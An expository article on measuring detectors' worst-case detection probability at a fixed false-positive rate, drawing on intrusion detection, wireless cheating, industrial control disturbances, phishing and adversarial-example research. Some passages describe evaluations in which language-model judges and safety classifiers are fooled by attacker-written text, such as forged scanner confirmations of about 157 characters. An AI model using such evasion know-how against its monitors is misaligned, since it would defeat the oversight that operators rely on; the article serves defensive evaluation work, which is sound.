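# Measuring a detector's worst case: minimum detection probability under constrained attacks, reported with the false-positive rate

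## Detectors, their two error rates and the worst case

A detector scores each input or stretch of behaviour and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Examples include spam filters, network intrusion monitors, alarms on industrial plant and filters that screen prompts to language models. Testers usually run a detector on a collection of known attacks and report the share it catches. That share describes how well the detector works against an attacker who ignores it. An attacker who knows about the detector will pick the available attack least likely to raise an alarm. The probability that this attack raises an alarm is the detector's worst-case detection probability. This probability means little without the false-positive rate, which is the rate at which the same detector raises alarms on ordinary use at the same threshold.

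### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, split a detector into an algorithm that produces scores and a decision maker that sets the threshold. An operator can change the threshold quickly, but changing how the algorithm produces scores usually means building a new detector.

Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of benign inputs, those from ordinary use with no attacker, on which the detector raises an alarm. The detection probability is the probability that a given attack raises an alarm. When measured on test data, it is called the true-positive rate (TPR).

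Suppose testers run a detector on 1,000 benign inputs and 100 attacks. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 50 benign inputs and 90 attacks, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 5% and its true-positive rate (TPR) is 90%. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags 10 benign inputs and 70 attacks, so the FPR falls to 1% and the TPR to 70%. A threshold and the two rates it produces are called an operating point. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags every input.

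On a finite test set, the ROC curve is a staircase. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop, and read each detector's TPR at the last corner within the permitted FPR. Plotting software tends to draw sloped lines between the corners, but no single threshold produces the points on those lines. An operator can reach them only by choosing at random between two thresholds, as Cárdenas and colleagues do.

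Many papers report the area under the ROC curve instead of an operating point. The area equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, and it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would choose. Blakely fixed the main FPR at 0.1% before seeing any results. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so an FPR of 0.1% produces about three false alarms and an FPR of 1% produces about 29.

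### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The standard way of choosing between detectors comes from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, by Neyman and Pearson (1933). They looked for rules that would keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run, rather than trying to establish whether any particular hypothesis is true. Their model rule works like a detector. It computes a quantity *x* from the observations and rejects the hypothesis when *x* exceeds a limit. Such a rule can reject a true hypothesis (a false alarm) or accept a false one (a missed attack). Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the consequences, and they left that balance to the investigator.

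For an acceptable FPR α, the best detector is the one with the highest detection probability among all detectors with that FPR. To build it, we divide each possible observation's probability under attack by its probability under benign use. The detector raises the alarm on the observations with the highest ratios, which we add in descending order until their benign probabilities sum to α. Any other choice replaces some of these observations with ones that have lower ratios, and so gives a lower detection probability at the same FPR.

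*An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (2026) derives a detection limit for monitors that look for tampering with satellite timing signals. When the defender knows the attack's exact shape over time, even the best test at FPR α catches it at least half the time only if E, a measure of how strongly the attack stands out from the noise, is at least z²/2. Here z is the level, in standard deviations, that normally distributed noise exceeds with probability α. The threshold for E is about 2.7 at an FPR of 1% and 4.8 at 0.1%.

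All of this assumes one known attack. The defender can then compare the attack's distribution with that of benign use, and the operator can tell from a single detection rate at a stated FPR how often the attack will get through.

### When the attacker chooses

Neyman and Pearson had already shown that, within a set of "admissible" alternatives, the best test against one need not be the best against another. One of their examples, about the mean of a normal population, also applies to a sensor. Suppose the average of a batch of readings has a standard error of one unit, and the operator accepts an FPR of 5%. If an attacker can only push the readings up, the best test raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.645 units above its usual value. This test catches an upward push of three units 91% of the time, but a downward push of the same size only about twice in a million tries.

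The operator can instead split the 5% between the two directions and raise the alarm beyond 1.96 units either way. This test catches 85% of three-unit pushes in either direction. It detects six percentage points fewer of the upward attacks, but against an attacker who is free to choose the direction, it raises detection from almost zero to 85%. Neyman and Pearson wrote that where no rule is best against every alternative, "some further principle must be introduced". One such principle, known as minimax, is to pick the rule whose lowest detection probability is highest.

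A pooled detection rate can hide the same weakness. Suppose that the 100 attacks in the earlier example were of two kinds, 75 of kind A and 25 of kind B:

| Threshold | Alarms on benign inputs | All attacks caught | Kind A caught | Kind B caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 75 of 75 (100%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| 0.8 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 69 of 75 (92%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

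Raising the threshold lowers the pooled detection rate by 20 points, which an operator might well accept for a fivefold cut in false alarms. But detection of kind B falls from 60% to 4%. Once attackers discover this, they will use kind B, and the pooled rate of 70% will no longer predict how often attacks are detected.

Blakely's measurements on the real plant have much the same pattern. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best of four classical statistical detectors reached a TPR of 1.00 on seven of nine simulated attacks. It reached 0.06 on an artificial oscillation in the flow readings, and 0.00 on a replay of old readings in place of live ones. The mean TPR over the nine attacks is 0.78, but the TPR against an attacker who can replay readings is zero. These TPRs are the fraction of disturbed instants that a detector flags, so 0.06 could still mean several alarms over an hour-long attack. An evaluation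 therefore has to specify what stretch of behaviour a "detection" covers.

Blakely also shows how a blind spot arises. One of the four detectors, which scores how fast readings change, separated four of the attacks perfectly from normal data. But it ranked a sensor frozen at a false value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor's readings always contain some noise. A detector that compares levels separated the frozen sensor perfectly from normal data.

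Blakely's attacks were static and prepared without reference to the detectors. The lowest of the nine detection results is therefore an upper bound on what an attacker could reach by searching for the least detectable attack, though for replay, detection was already as low as it could go.

The formal definition replaces the list of attacks with everything the attacker may do. An attack policy π is the attacker's complete rule for choosing what to do. It may be random, and it may depend on what the detector does. The admissible set Π contains every policy that the evaluation allows, within numerical budgets on the attacker's means and above a harm floor, the least damage that counts as an attack. With the threshold set so that the FPR is α:

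**worst-case detection probability at α = min over π in Π of P(alarm | π)**

(If no single policy attains the lowest value, the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum.) The true detection rate for any mix of attacks from Π is a weighted average of the individual policies' detection probabilities, so it cannot be lower than the minimum. How far above the minimum it lies depends on the mix, which the tester chose.

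The definition needs α because an alarm that is always on has a worst-case detection probability of 100%. An alarm that ignores its input and goes off at random with probability α catches each attack with probability α, whatever the attacker does. A detector's worst-case detection probability should therefore be higher than α. In the table, 4% detection of kind B at an FPR of 1% is not much better than a random alarm with the same FPR, and the one-sided sensor test, with almost no detection of downward pushes at an FPR of 5%, is much worse than one. How large an α an operator can tolerate depends partly on how rare attacks are, since even a low FPR can produce far more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare.

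### Who moves first

Taking the minimum assumes an order of moves. The defender fixes the detector, threshold included, and the attacker then responds to it.

The defender's task is much easier when the order is reversed and the attacker moves first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them. If the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules on this point might have prevented a cycle in which researchers published detectors for manipulated images and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them.

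The sensor gives the size of the effect in one small case. If the attacker has to commit to a direction first, the defender picks the matching one-sided test and catches 91% of three-unit pushes. If the defender has to commit first, the most that any test can guarantee is 85%. In general, writing d for the detector, all at the same FPR:

**max over d of min over π of P(alarm | d, π) ≤ min over π of max over d of P(alarm | d, π)**

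The left side is what a defender can guarantee by moving first, and the right side what a defender can guarantee by moving second.

Papers often don't state whether the defender or the attacker moves first. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, notes that giving the attacker full access to the model, the "white box" setting, already implies that the defender moved first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker may know and do. If the defender later changes the detector, an adaptive attack has to take account of the change. A worst-case figure therefore applies only to the version tested, and a detector that has been retrained or given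 a new threshold needs a new measurement.

### The Cárdenas–Baras framework

Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, set out what an evaluator must specify for a worst-case claim to have a definite meaning, using cryptography as their model. An encryption scheme is secure if no algorithm that runs in reasonable time can identify, with probability significantly better than one half, which of two messages a ciphertext hides. The same definition is harder to satisfy if the attacker can also obtain encryptions of messages they choose.

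Their framework has seven components, which the table lists for two of their examples. In one, an operator decides when to investigate audit logs. In the other, a wireless network checks for nodes that cheat by waiting less time than they should before transmitting.

| Component | Audit logs | Wireless network |
|---|---|---|
| Desired properties | Few errors in deciding when to investigate | Fast detection of cheats at an acceptable FPR |
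| Design space | Any random mix of four responses to the alarm | Any sequential test with the required error rates |
| Adversary's information | Everything the operator knows | Everything the designer knows |
| Adversary's capabilities | Any frequency of attack | Any distribution of independent waiting times that is greedy enough |
| Adversary's goal | To make the metric as bad as possible | To make the metric as bad as possible |
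| Evaluation metric | Probability of error | Expected number of observations before a decision |
| Model assumptions | The attacker cannot change the detector's FPR or TPR | The designer knows how honest nodes behave |

The adversary's capabilities define a feasible class of attackers, which serves as the admissible set Π. Cárdenas and Baras call a system secure only if its metric holds for every attacker in that class.

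The audit-log example is small enough to solve by hand. The detector is poor, with an FPR of 50% and a TPR of 75%, and the attacker controls only p, the fraction of events that are attacks. An operator who always follows the alarm errs with probability 0.5 − 0.25p, which an attacker can raise to one half by not attacking at all. An operator who never investigates errs with probability p, which can reach 1. An operator who follows the alarm with probability 0.8 and otherwise does not investigate errs with probability 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.25p) + 0.2p, which equals 0.4 for every p. This strategy guarantees an error rate of 40% against every attacker in the class, and no other strategy guarantees a lower one.

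Cárdenas and Baras distinguish an *evaluation attack*, which aims to make the metric as bad as possible, from a *base system attack*, which pursues the attacker's own goals. A spammer, for example, wants mail delivered and doesn't particularly want to maximise the filter's errors. Modelling the attacker's real goals can be more realistic, but if the evaluator guesses them wrongly, the detector may do worse than the evaluation predicted. Assuming an evaluation attack gives a floor on performance that holds whatever the attacker wants, as long as the attacker stays within the feasible class, but that floor may be too pessimistic.

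This evaluation can change which operating point looks best. Cárdenas and colleagues tried it on a simple intrusion detector that raises an alarm when a program runs with a buffer longer than some threshold. Their test data held 81,108 program runs, 13 of them attacks. A threshold of 399 caught all 13 at an FPR of 0.028%, while a threshold of 773 caught ten with no false alarms. With a cost of 850 for a missed attack and 100 for a false alarm, 399 had the lower cost. When they assumed that an intruder would get a further 10% of attacks past either threshold and that false alarms would rise slightly, 773 had the lower cost. On three other weeks of data, the cost per run was 0.027 at 773 and 0.069 at 399.

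The example is weaker than it looks. The two thresholds have almost the same loss under the assumed intruder, about 0.052 per run each, so a slightly different assumption would have kept 399 as the better threshold. No attacker in the other three weeks responded to the detector. Part of the change came from ordinary programs such as grep running with long strings. The 10% was the evaluators' own estimate of what an intruder could do, and they had not searched for attacks that get past the detector.

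## Deciding which attacks count

A worst-case figure depends as much on the set of attacks as on the detector. Leaving out the one attack that a detector misses raises its score without improving the detector, and including attacks that nobody could catch makes every detector score badly. Evaluators therefore need to define the set of allowed attacks before they look for the minimum, precisely enough that someone else could check whether a given attack belongs to it.

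*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Capabilities include the parts of the input the attacker can reach, the budget, and validity constraints, such as that altered malware must still run. The threat model should also include a harm floor, the minimum harm an attack must cause to count.

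### Goals, knowledge and access

What counts as a miss depends on the attacker's goal, and is less obvious when a detector has more than two outputs. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compares language-model judges and safety classifiers in a setting where a message can pass, go to review or be blocked. It counts an attack as a success even if the message only moves from "block" to "review". An operator whose staff read every message sent for review might count "review" as a detection, which would give a higher detection rate on the same data.

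Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret, but it should be easy to replace after a leak, and the attacker should not be able to work it out by querying the system. If the defender draws new random numbers for each input, they meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

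An attacker's access is separate from its knowledge. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, the attacker writes text that the judge reads but cannot change the developer's question to the judge. In one test, the experimenters, acting as the developer, moved attack text into the developer's instructions to see how much its position mattered. They did not treat this as something the attacker could do.

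### The null attack

If the set of attacks has no harm floor, the attacker can behave exactly like an ordinary user. This null attack raises an alarm with probability α, the detector's false-positive rate, so the worst-case detection probability cannot exceed α. An alarm that fires at random with probability α already reaches that limit, so the evaluation cannot distinguish a good detector from a useless one.

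A search algorithm can also produce a null attack by accident, by altering a real attack until it has no effect. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who cuts off an area's water by closing valves. A valve's position runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). An algorithm that adjusts the attack to get past the detector may set the valve to 1, which triggers no alarm but also restores the water. Common measures of robustness would still count this as a successful evasion.

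To filter out such cases, Perales Gómez and colleagues train additional "support models" on the same data. They discard an altered attack as harmless if all the models classify it as normal, and keep it if the models disagree. They tested this on two neural networks monitoring a simulated chemical process. Attacks had to change by about 60% of the original sample to evade one network and by 111% to evade the other. However, the filter also discards harmful attacks that all the models classify as normal, which can make a detector look more robust than it is. Running the altered attack through the simulator and measuring the damage would be a more direct test.

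Evaluators also have to decide whether the floor applies to every attack or only to the attacker's average. Suppose the floor is an average of 10 units of damage, and an attack that does 20 units triggers the alarm 90% of the time. The attacker can launch it in half of all attempts and behave normally in the rest. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection probability per attempt falls to 45.5%, although the damaging attack still triggers the alarm 90% of the time.

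### How greedy a wireless cheater must be

The wireless network in Cárdenas and Baras has a harm floor that evaluators can adjust. Before transmitting, each node waits a random time between 0 and W, and the node with the shortest wait goes first. With n honest nodes and one cheater, a fair share of the channel is 1/(n + 1). Cárdenas and Baras admit every distribution of waiting times that gives the cheater at least η times this share:

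**Π(η) = all densities f with ∫ (1 − x/W)ⁿ f(x) dx ≥ η/(n + 1)**

Here f is the density of the cheater's waiting times, the integral runs from 0 to W, and (1 − x/W)ⁿ is the probability that all n honest nodes wait longer than x. An honest node's uniform waiting times make the integral exactly 1/(n + 1), so they are in the set when η = 1 but not when η is larger. When η = n + 1, the cheater never waits and takes the whole channel.

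*An Analytic Framework for Modeling and Detecting Access Layer Misbehavior* (Radosavac, Moustakides and colleagues, 2008) corrects this example and works it out in detail. In the real protocol, a node's countdown pauses while another node transmits and then resumes where it stopped, so the cheater's long-run share depends only on its average wait. For example, a cheater that faces two honest nodes and waits either 0 or W/2, with equal probability, gets 62.5% of the channel under the earlier formula but 50% under the corrected one. If η is 1.8, which sets the threshold at a 60% share, this attack counts under the earlier formula but not under the corrected one.

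Their detector keeps collecting waiting times until it has enough evidence to decide, with the false-positive rate and the miss rate fixed in advance. The attacker's aim is to delay the decision. For small error rates, Radosavac and colleagues proved that the hardest cheater to detect only just meets the floor, and draws its waits from a density that falls off exponentially from zero. With two honest nodes and both error rates at 1%, their approximate formula gives these delays:

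| η | Cheater's share of the channel | Longest average wait allowed | Average number of waits before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 33.7% | 0.49 W | about 13,600 |
| 1.1 | 36.7% | 0.43 W | about 160 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.25 W | about 11 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.125 W | about 4 |

An honest node waits 0.5 W on average. As η approaches 1, the least detectable cheater becomes indistinguishable from an honest node, and the detection delay grows without limit. Radosavac and colleagues deliberately excluded marginal cheats because they barely affect the network and responding to them would use energy and bandwidth. Someone still has to choose η, and lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 makes the worst case take about 15 times as long to detect.

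The cheater's waits must also be independent of one another, so the set excludes nodes that cheat only when they have urgent traffic and nodes that change their behaviour over time.

### What budgets limit and what they miss

For images, the budget is usually a limit on a perturbation norm, which measures how much the attack changes the pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L0 is the number of values changed.

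These norms allow quite different attacks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2 and an L∞ norm of 0.03. An attacker with the same L2 limit could instead change 148 values from 0 to 1, which gives an L∞ norm of 1. Moving a picture one pixel to the side can change most of its values, so all of these norms can count it as a large change even though hardly anyone would notice.

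Carlini and colleagues call norm budgets "highly limited" as models of real threats but find them useful because they are precise. They think a detector that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions, though success against small perturbations doesn't guarantee success in those conditions.

With other kinds of data, a small change can produce something that could not exist. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests classifiers of network traffic by changing each standardised feature by up to a set limit, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.50. Its evasion results do not establish that every altered record could occur as valid traffic, since a changed packet count might be inconsistent with the byte count. Including impossible attacks can make the minimum detection probability look lower than it is, and omitting possible ones can make it look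 higher. For malware, the size of the change may not matter, because the attacker can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its damage.

Counting edited features has a different problem, since it treats every edit as equally hard. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns each edit a cost, because changing a phishing site's surface and changing its infrastructure take different amounts of effort. Each possible combination of features is a point in a graph, and each allowed edit is a link between points, with a length equal to its cost. A standard shortest-path search then finds the exact lowest-cost way past the classifier, if there is one within the budget. The result is exact only for the edits and costs that the evaluators chose. If they set the cost of an easy edit too high, they will leave easy attacks out of the set.

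A distortion limit is meant instead to ensure that the result still looks or sounds right. In another example from Cárdenas and Baras, a detector checks pictures or recordings for a hidden watermark, and the attacker may alter them as long as the average distortion stays below a fixed limit. Because the limit is on the average, the attacker could leave nine pictures alone and distort the tenth ten times as much. The distortion measure also may not match what people notice. If the attacker has to sell the altered pictures, a panel of viewers may be a better test of validity than a formula.

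Limits on queries and computing time restrict the search for an attack rather than the attack itself. An attacker limited to 100 queries may never find the least detectable input, even if that input is very close to the original. But a query limit does not cover work that the attacker does offline on a copy of the detector. Nor does it cover queries made by other people, and one attacker may make a million queries to find an attack that others then use without making any. Limits on computing time have the same weakness, and they go out of date as hardware gets cheaper. A query or time limit therefore needs to cover the preparation of an attack as well as its use.

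### Larger budgets and the forged-evidence study

A budget is nested if everything the attacker can do with a small budget is also allowed with a larger one. Write Π(B) for the attacks that cost at most B. If B₁ ≤ B₂, then Π(B₁) is contained in Π(B₂), and so, for the same detector and threshold:

**min over π in Π(B₂) of P(alarm | π) ≤ min over π in Π(B₁) of P(alarm | π)**

The worst-case detection probability can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. If a measured curve rises by more than sampling error can explain, the search at the larger budget missed an attack that the search at the smaller one found. Evaluators can avoid this by carrying the best attack from each budget over to the next.

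An attack budget should be defined as "at most B" rather than "exactly B". The sets of attacks allowed by "exactly B" aren't nested as B grows, and a large change may be easier to detect than a small one.

Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, used a nested budget to study software that tests other systems for security holes. The software sends a probe, reads the response and decides whether it confirms a vulnerability. An attacker who can write part of the response may be able to forge the confirmation, leading analysts to investigate a hole that doesn't exist. The error here is a false alarm instead of a missed attack, but the budget works the same way. It is the fraction of the response body that the attacker may write. For each budget B, they measured the share of cases in which some text at most B times as long as the body produced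 a false confirmation.

One study tested 147 cases at 13 budgets and included only cases that the checks had judged correctly before the attack, so that existing mistakes would not count as successful forgeries. A fixed rule that searched the response for certain words broke at a budget of 2%, or about six characters in a response of median length. Eight language models with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters, acting as judges, broke at a median budget of 50%, or about 157 characters.

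The comparison of 2% with 50% needs some care because the median covers only the five judges that broke. The other three failed in fewer than 3% of cases at any budget. Breaking points can also correspond to very different error rates, because each is the budget at which a check reaches half of its total rise in errors. One model's breaking point of 60% corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, while the rule's 2% corresponds to an error rate of at least half. The full curve is therefore more informative than the breaking point.

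The fraction also makes the rule look weaker on long responses, even though the attacker does the same work. Three characters can be enough to fool the rule, and they make up 1% of a 300-character response but only 0.03% of a 10,000-character one. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore also searched for the shortest text that would fool each check. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) similarly distinguishes image attacks that do as much as they can within a fixed budget from those that look for the smallest change that works. If the search is perfect, both kinds give the same curve, because the share of cases in which an attack succeeds at budget B is the share whose smallest successful change is no larger than B.

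The two searches gave different results. In the experiment with fixed budgets, where the attacker chose from a prepared list of texts, attacks on one of the judges, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, almost never succeeded. In the search for the shortest text, attacks on the same model succeeded in eight of 12 cases, with a median text length of 79 characters. The two experiments used different cases and 12 is a small sample, but the prepared list probably restricted the attacker more than the budget did. Such a list helps define the admissible set, so evaluators should report it along with the budget.

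The attacker's access also made a large difference. A check was generally forgeable if it based its decision on something the attacker could write and the attacker could know which value would decide it. Fujiyama and Shamim scored 10,925 checks from a public collection and found 585 that an attacker who controlled only the response could not forge. When the attacker was the scanned machine itself, which also sees the tester's secret values and callback addresses, it could forge every check. They found a policy for combining checks that cut successful forgeries from 97% to 0%, but it works only against an outsider. It also reduced the share of observed findings that the software confirmed, from 100% to 18%.

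### Industrial disturbances inside a normal range

Blakely's admissible set limits the values a reading may take, not the size of the change an attacker may make. The study alters readings from a period of normal operation and gives them to detectors trained on the originals. Its nine disturbances are based on plant control flaws identified in a safety analysis. Each disturbance is defined by the roles it needs, such as a flow to oscillate and a pressure that should respond, and a separate file assigns instruments to those roles. The same disturbance can therefore run on both the 143-channel sodium loop and the 53-channel simulated chemical process. Two of the nine could not run on the simulator because it lacks the equipment they need.

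For each channel, an admissibility envelope records the range that the channel normally occupies and a ceiling above it. Four severity tiers then decide how the altered values spread across the permitted range:

| Tier | How the altered values spread | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Like the channel's own normal variation | The observed range |
| 2 | Widely, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the range | The physics and how channels affect each other |
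| 3 | Mostly near the two ends of the range | The same, with a willingness to sit at the limits |
| 4 | As in tier 3, over a range extended far beyond both ends | Nothing (a control condition) |

On one simulator channel, the standard deviation is about 5% of the range in tier 1 and 17% in tier 2. Blakely reports detection mainly at tier 2. Tier 1 imitates normal variation so closely that it is nearly a null attack. At tiers 3 and 4, a simple alarm on each channel's limits should catch the disturbances that leave the range, but it caught few of them. At tier 2 no disturbance leaves the range, so the limit alarm cannot detect any.

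The tiers resemble a series of rising minimum harm levels rather than nested budgets, since each one forces the attacker to do something more conspicuous. Tiers 1 to 3 cover the same range, and a single value from tier 1 can be more extreme than one from tier 3. On the real plant, average separation between normal and altered readings improved from tier 1 to tier 4 for nine of the 11 detectors. An attacker allowed tier 3 could choose tier 1 and be harder to detect.

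The 11 detectors belong to four families. Four use classical statistics and two are neural networks. The others look for broken dependencies between channels or learn a causal graph of the process. This table gives the best result in the classical and neural families at tier 2, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Disturbance | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
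|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors moved together | 1.00 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Coupled channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Sensors pinned at a fixed value | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | – |
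| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detection rates in the simulator poorly predicted those on the plant. The classical family's result for the flow oscillation fell from 1.00 in the simulator to 0.06 on the plant, where the best neural result was 0.12. The ranking of the detectors carried over better, but about 22% of pairs changed order between the two processes at this false-positive rate. Blakely cannot attribute the difference to simulation itself, because the two processes also differ.

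Each figure also comes from whichever detector in its family did best on that disturbance, so the classical columns don't describe any one detector. The classical detector that scores how fast readings change did no better than chance when coupled channels moved by a constant amount, because a constant shift doesn't change the differences between consecutive readings. The 1.00 in that row comes from another detector. Choosing the best detector for each attack lets the defender choose after seeing the attack, and an operator who must choose one detector in advance may do worse.

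Replay scored 0.00 with every family on both processes, partly because it is close to a null attack. The replayed readings are the plant's own, and the plant was in a steady state in 96.4% of the labelled segments. A detector should flag such readings about as often as it flags normal ones, and a rate of 0.1% rounds to 0.00. Replay is dangerous when it conceals another problem, but Blakely altered only the recorded readings and did not show any effect on the process. If a harm floor required the attacker to damage the plant behind the replay, a channel that the attacker had not replaced might reveal the attack. The result still shows that these detectors cannot recognise replay from the replayed readings alone.

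Blakely states that "admissible" means only that a reading stays within its envelope, not that an attacker could physically produce it. The plant's envelope comes entirely from its own past readings, as do the limits of 51 of the simulator's 53 channels. Disturbances to valves and setpoints are written into the record afterwards, so the control system never responds to them, which could make them easier or harder to detect. The disturbances are also static. An attacker who could query a detector, or who pushed the process as far as possible without crossing the detector's threshold, would be a stronger threat than any of the nine.

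An earlier plan had stricter validity constraints. The April slides for *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026) listed ten physical checks on the sodium loop, including an energy balance and a 5°C limit on differences between sensors. Such checks can reject physically impossible combinations of readings even when each reading is within its own range. Separate envelopes for each channel cannot do this, but they are much easier to transfer to another plant.

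### Sets that are too narrow, too wide or chosen too late

The narrowest common choice is to test a detector on new samples of the attacks used to train it, which measures its performance only against an attacker who never adapts. Carlini and colleagues argue that adding well-known attacks with their standard settings isn't enough either, because other researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. They regard resisting an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as the bare minimum.

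A narrow set of attacks can still give a useful result if readers know which way it biases that result. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, the attacker can remove suspicious features from a site but cannot add reassuring ones, which the paper describes as a lower bound on what attackers can do. Allowing more attacks can lower the minimum detection probability but cannot raise it, so the paper's figures are upper bounds on the classifiers' robustness to attackers with more freedom.

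At the other extreme, an attacker with no constraints could change the detector's internal weights, or replace a picture with a picture of something else. No detector can pass such a test, so it cannot help anyone choose between detectors. Evaluators can check for this problem by looking for an attack in the set that produces exactly the same observations as benign use. If there is one, every detector's minimum detection probability is at most its false-positive rate. The evaluators may have set the harm floor too low, or the attack may do real damage that the detector cannot observe. In that second case, removing the attack from the set would hide the problem, and the defender needs another source of evidence, such as a sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

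Changing the set after seeing the results is riskier still, because it's easy to find a reason to exclude an inconvenient attack. In Blakely's results for the plant, the lowest classical figure is 0.00. Without replay it would be 0.06, and without the flow oscillation as well it would be 1.00. Someone could argue that either attack is unrealistic, but the argument is much more convincing if it's made before the measurement. Blakely declined to set a pass mark for detection because the numbers were already known.

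Evaluators sometimes learn something during a test that justifies changing which attacks count. Fujiyama and Shamim predicted which of 16 new checks an attacker could forge, and recorded the predictions before writing any attacks. After one prediction failed, they allowed the attacker to insert a line break, which a real attacker might well be able to do, and applied the new rule to all seven checks in that module. They published both scores, with 13 predictions correct under the original rule and all 16 correct under the new one.

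Researchers who attack someone else's detector also have to stay within the set of allowed attacks. If a defence's designers claim that it withstands changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that only an attack within that limit refutes the claim. An attack within some other limit, such as an L∞ norm of 0.1, may show that the defence is of little practical use, but the claim doesn't cover it.

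## What the minimum is taken over

After choosing a set of attacks, evaluators have to combine many results into one number. They can average over the attacks or use one of three figures that could each be called a worst case. These four figures can differ widely on the same data because each describes a different attacker.

### Four figures from one set of results

Suppose testers take ten spam messages and disguise each one in three ways, A, B and C. They run all 30 versions through a filter without changing its threshold, so the false-positive rate stays the same throughout. The filter misses each disguise on two messages, and the misses fall on different messages:

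| Disguise | Messages 1–2 | Messages 3–4 | Messages 5–6 | Messages 7–10 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | missed | caught | caught | caught | 80% |
| B | caught | missed | caught | caught | 80% |
| C | caught | caught | missed | caught | 80% |
| All three caught? | no | no | no | yes | 40% |

Write D(a, x) for the probability that attack a on input x raises an alarm, which here is always 0 or 1. The four figures are:

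| Figure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | mean over a and x of D(a, x) | 80% |
| Worst single attack | min over a of [mean over x of D(a, x)] | 80% |
| Per-input worst case | mean over x of [min over a of D(a, x)] | 40% |
| Campaign of N attempts | mean over x of P(all N attempts on x raise an alarm) | 80%, 60% or 40% |

The three campaign results are for a spammer who sends one, two or three different versions of each message and needs only one to arrive.

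The per-input worst case can never be higher than the worst single attack. On any message, the least detectable version is at most as detectable as version A, so the average of these minima is at most A's detection rate. The same holds for B and C, and therefore for whichever has the lowest rate:

**mean over x of [min over a of D(a, x)] ≤ min over a of [mean over x of D(a, x)]**

The minimum of an expectation is at least the expectation of the minimum, and the two are equal if one attack is the least detectable on every input. For example, if the filter had missed all three disguises on the same two messages, every figure in the table would be 80%.

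More generally, suppose a detector misses each of k attacks on a share m of the inputs. The per-input worst-case detection rate then lies between max(0, 1 − km) and 1 − m. Per-attack detection rates don't show where in this range it falls, so evaluators need to keep the results for each input.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the per-input figure, although they note that the worst single attack often comes very close to it. They also want to avoid comparisons in which one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, because these don't show which defence is stronger.

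### Which attacker each figure describes

The average describes attackers who ignore the detector and use the attacks on the testers' list in the same proportions as the testers did. The worst single attack describes someone who knows each attack's overall detection rate but has to use the same attack for every message, such as a spammer who buys one disguising tool and can't test messages before sending them. The per-input worst case describes a spammer who knows which version of each message will get through.

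A rule for choosing a disguise for each message is an attack policy. The worst single attack is the minimum detection probability over policies that always use the same disguise, and the per-input worst case is the minimum over all policies, including those that can choose a different disguise for each message. Evaluators who choose between these two figures are therefore choosing which policies belong in the admissible set.

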